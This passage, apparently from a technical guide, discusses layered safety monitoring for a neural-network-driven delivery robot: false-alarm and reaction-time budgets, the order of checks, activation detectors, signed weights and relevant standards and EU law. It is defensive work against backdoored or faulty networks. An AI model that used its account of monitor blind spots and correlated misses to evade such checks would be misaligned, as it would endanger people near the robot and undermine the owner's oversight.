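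A second sensor of a different kind helps catch false readings. Feng and colleagues give the example of a camera that shows a sudden change in speed while the motion sensors register no acceleration. The monitor can then reject the suspect reading and switch to a safe fallback. Feng and colleagues also recommend that a robot's stopping functions keep working when its main controller is compromised. An emergency stop button that only sends a request to that controller would not meet this recommendation.

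Detectors that read the network's activations can't be fully separate, so the owner should at least install the software that exports the activations herself.

### A budget for false alarms

Every added monitor can raise false alarms, so the owner needs a limit for the whole system. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per step sounds low, but at five steps a second it gives

$$0.001 \times 5 \times 3600 = 18$$

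false alarms an hour. A robot that docks 20 times a day for 30 seconds each drives for ten minutes, or 3,000 steps, and would have three a day. To have only one a month, the rate must be about 1 in 90,000 steps. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 270,000 steps without a false alarm, which is three months of docking even if the steps are independent.

When either of two detectors can raise the alarm, their combined false alarm rate is at most the sum of their separate rates, whether or not they tend to err together. Rates of 0.1% and 0.05% therefore give at most 0.15%, or 27 false alarms an hour. The owner can therefore divide her monthly allowance of false alarms between the monitors.

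The combined rate of missed faults is harder to predict. If two detectors each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same faults, together they still miss 20%. Two detectors trained on the same recordings may well miss mostly the same faults.

Detectors with opposite weaknesses can miss fewer faults together than independent ones. Suppose half of all faults are fault A (the robot stops short) and half are fault B (it speeds up near the dock). The speed limit of 8 cm per second misses every fault A, and the 40-second deadline misses every fault B, so each rule misses 50% of faults. If their misses were independent, the two rules together would miss 25%, but here they miss none. Adding a different kind of check is therefore better than adding a second version of the same one.

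Requiring two signs at once, joined by "and", has the opposite effect. It reduces false alarms but misses more faults, as FIPER's results showed.

Varying the response by type of alarm can also make false alarms less disruptive. An alarm from an uncertain detector might only slow the robot to 2 cm per second and notify a person, while exceeding the speed limit stops it immediately. Three unnecessary slowdowns a day are tolerable in most buildings, but three emergency stops are probably not.

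### A budget for time

To prevent a collision, the robot has to notice the fault and stop within the distance available. The braking rule for safety filters extends to

$$v\,(t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{motor}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d,$$

where the four times cover taking the measurement, detecting the fault, choosing a response and the lag before the brakes act.

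Suppose that fault B makes the robot drive at 20 cm per second with a box 10 cm ahead, and that it can brake at 50 cm/s². Braking takes 4 cm, so it must start within 6 cm, or 0.3 seconds. If sensing takes 0.05 seconds, the decision 0.01 and the motor lag 0.04, the detector has 0.2 seconds, or one step. If the detector waits for three bad steps and the speed stays constant until braking, the robot would need 18 cm to stop.

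With a detection delay of 1.1 seconds, as in Choi and colleagues' test with a changed control gain, the docking robot would need 28 cm to stop. The owner could instead have the safety filter impose a modest speed limit near obstacles, which would make a slow detector useful. At 7.8 cm per second, the robot stops within 10 cm even after the same delay.

These calculations need worst-case times. Agarwal's limit of 2.2 milliseconds, for example, held in only 99% of steps, so at five steps a second, one step exceeds it every 20 seconds on average. A trusted timer like de Niz's handles those steps by sending a safe command when the filter is late.

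### An order for the checks

The two budgets suggest running cheap checks constantly and expensive ones rarely. A reasonable order is:

| When | Check | Typical time | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | Speed rule and safety filter | Microseconds to a few milliseconds | Replace the command |
| Every step | Difference from a reference controller, added up over time | Under a millisecond | Slow down or stop |
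| Every query to a large model | Detector that reads the activations | 3–21 milliseconds | Stop and keep a record |
| Every job | Deadline counted from the operator's order | Microseconds | Lock out the network and call a person |
| Every start | Owner's signature, attestation | Under a second for a small network | Don't start |
| Every release or update | Proofs, then tests on the robot's own computer | Seconds to days | Reject the network |

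The fast checks can also show where to run the slow ones. If the speed rule fails 10 cm from the dock, the owner can hash the weights again to rule out a swap, then run the verifier on a small region around that position. Searching that region is much faster than searching the whole floor, and the result would show whether the network or something else caused the fault.

Recent systems combine only a few of these layers. TrustVLA combines detection with image repair, and AttestLLM combines a start-up check with repeated checks during operation. Nobody seems to have published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of a robot that runs signed weights, monitors, a filter and proofs together. The detection rate of the full combination is therefore unknown, and we can't estimate it by simply multiplying the published figures for single layers. An owner would have to test the complete robot to find out.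 Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how many faults the system detects, its false alarms, its reaction time and how often it reaches a safe state in time.

### What standards and laws ask for

Aviation has a standard for the filter-and-fallback design, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe during design. It covers functions that were not developed to the usual aerospace standards, which includes most neural networks. The 2021 title covers aircraft in general, while an earlier title mentioned only unmanned aircraft, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues show in *ASTM F3269*. ASTM lists the 2021 version as active, and what seems to be the Japanese Standards Association's 2026 contents list includes it.

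Two other aviation documents deal with the network itself. In 2024, the European aviation regulator EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which gives guidance on systems that assist people or work alongside them. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, on how to develop and certify aircraft functions that use machine learning.

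The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. The standard doesn't cover a hospital delivery robot, but the robot's owner could adopt some of its requirements.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed and must collect evidence of changes to it. Signed weights and a protected log would help meet these duties, but neither would reveal a backdoor that was in the network from the start.

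Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to naming that threat. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, it will require measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect manipulation of training data and pre-trained components. Most of this duty falls on the system's provider, so if the owner suspects the provider, she still has to run her own checks.
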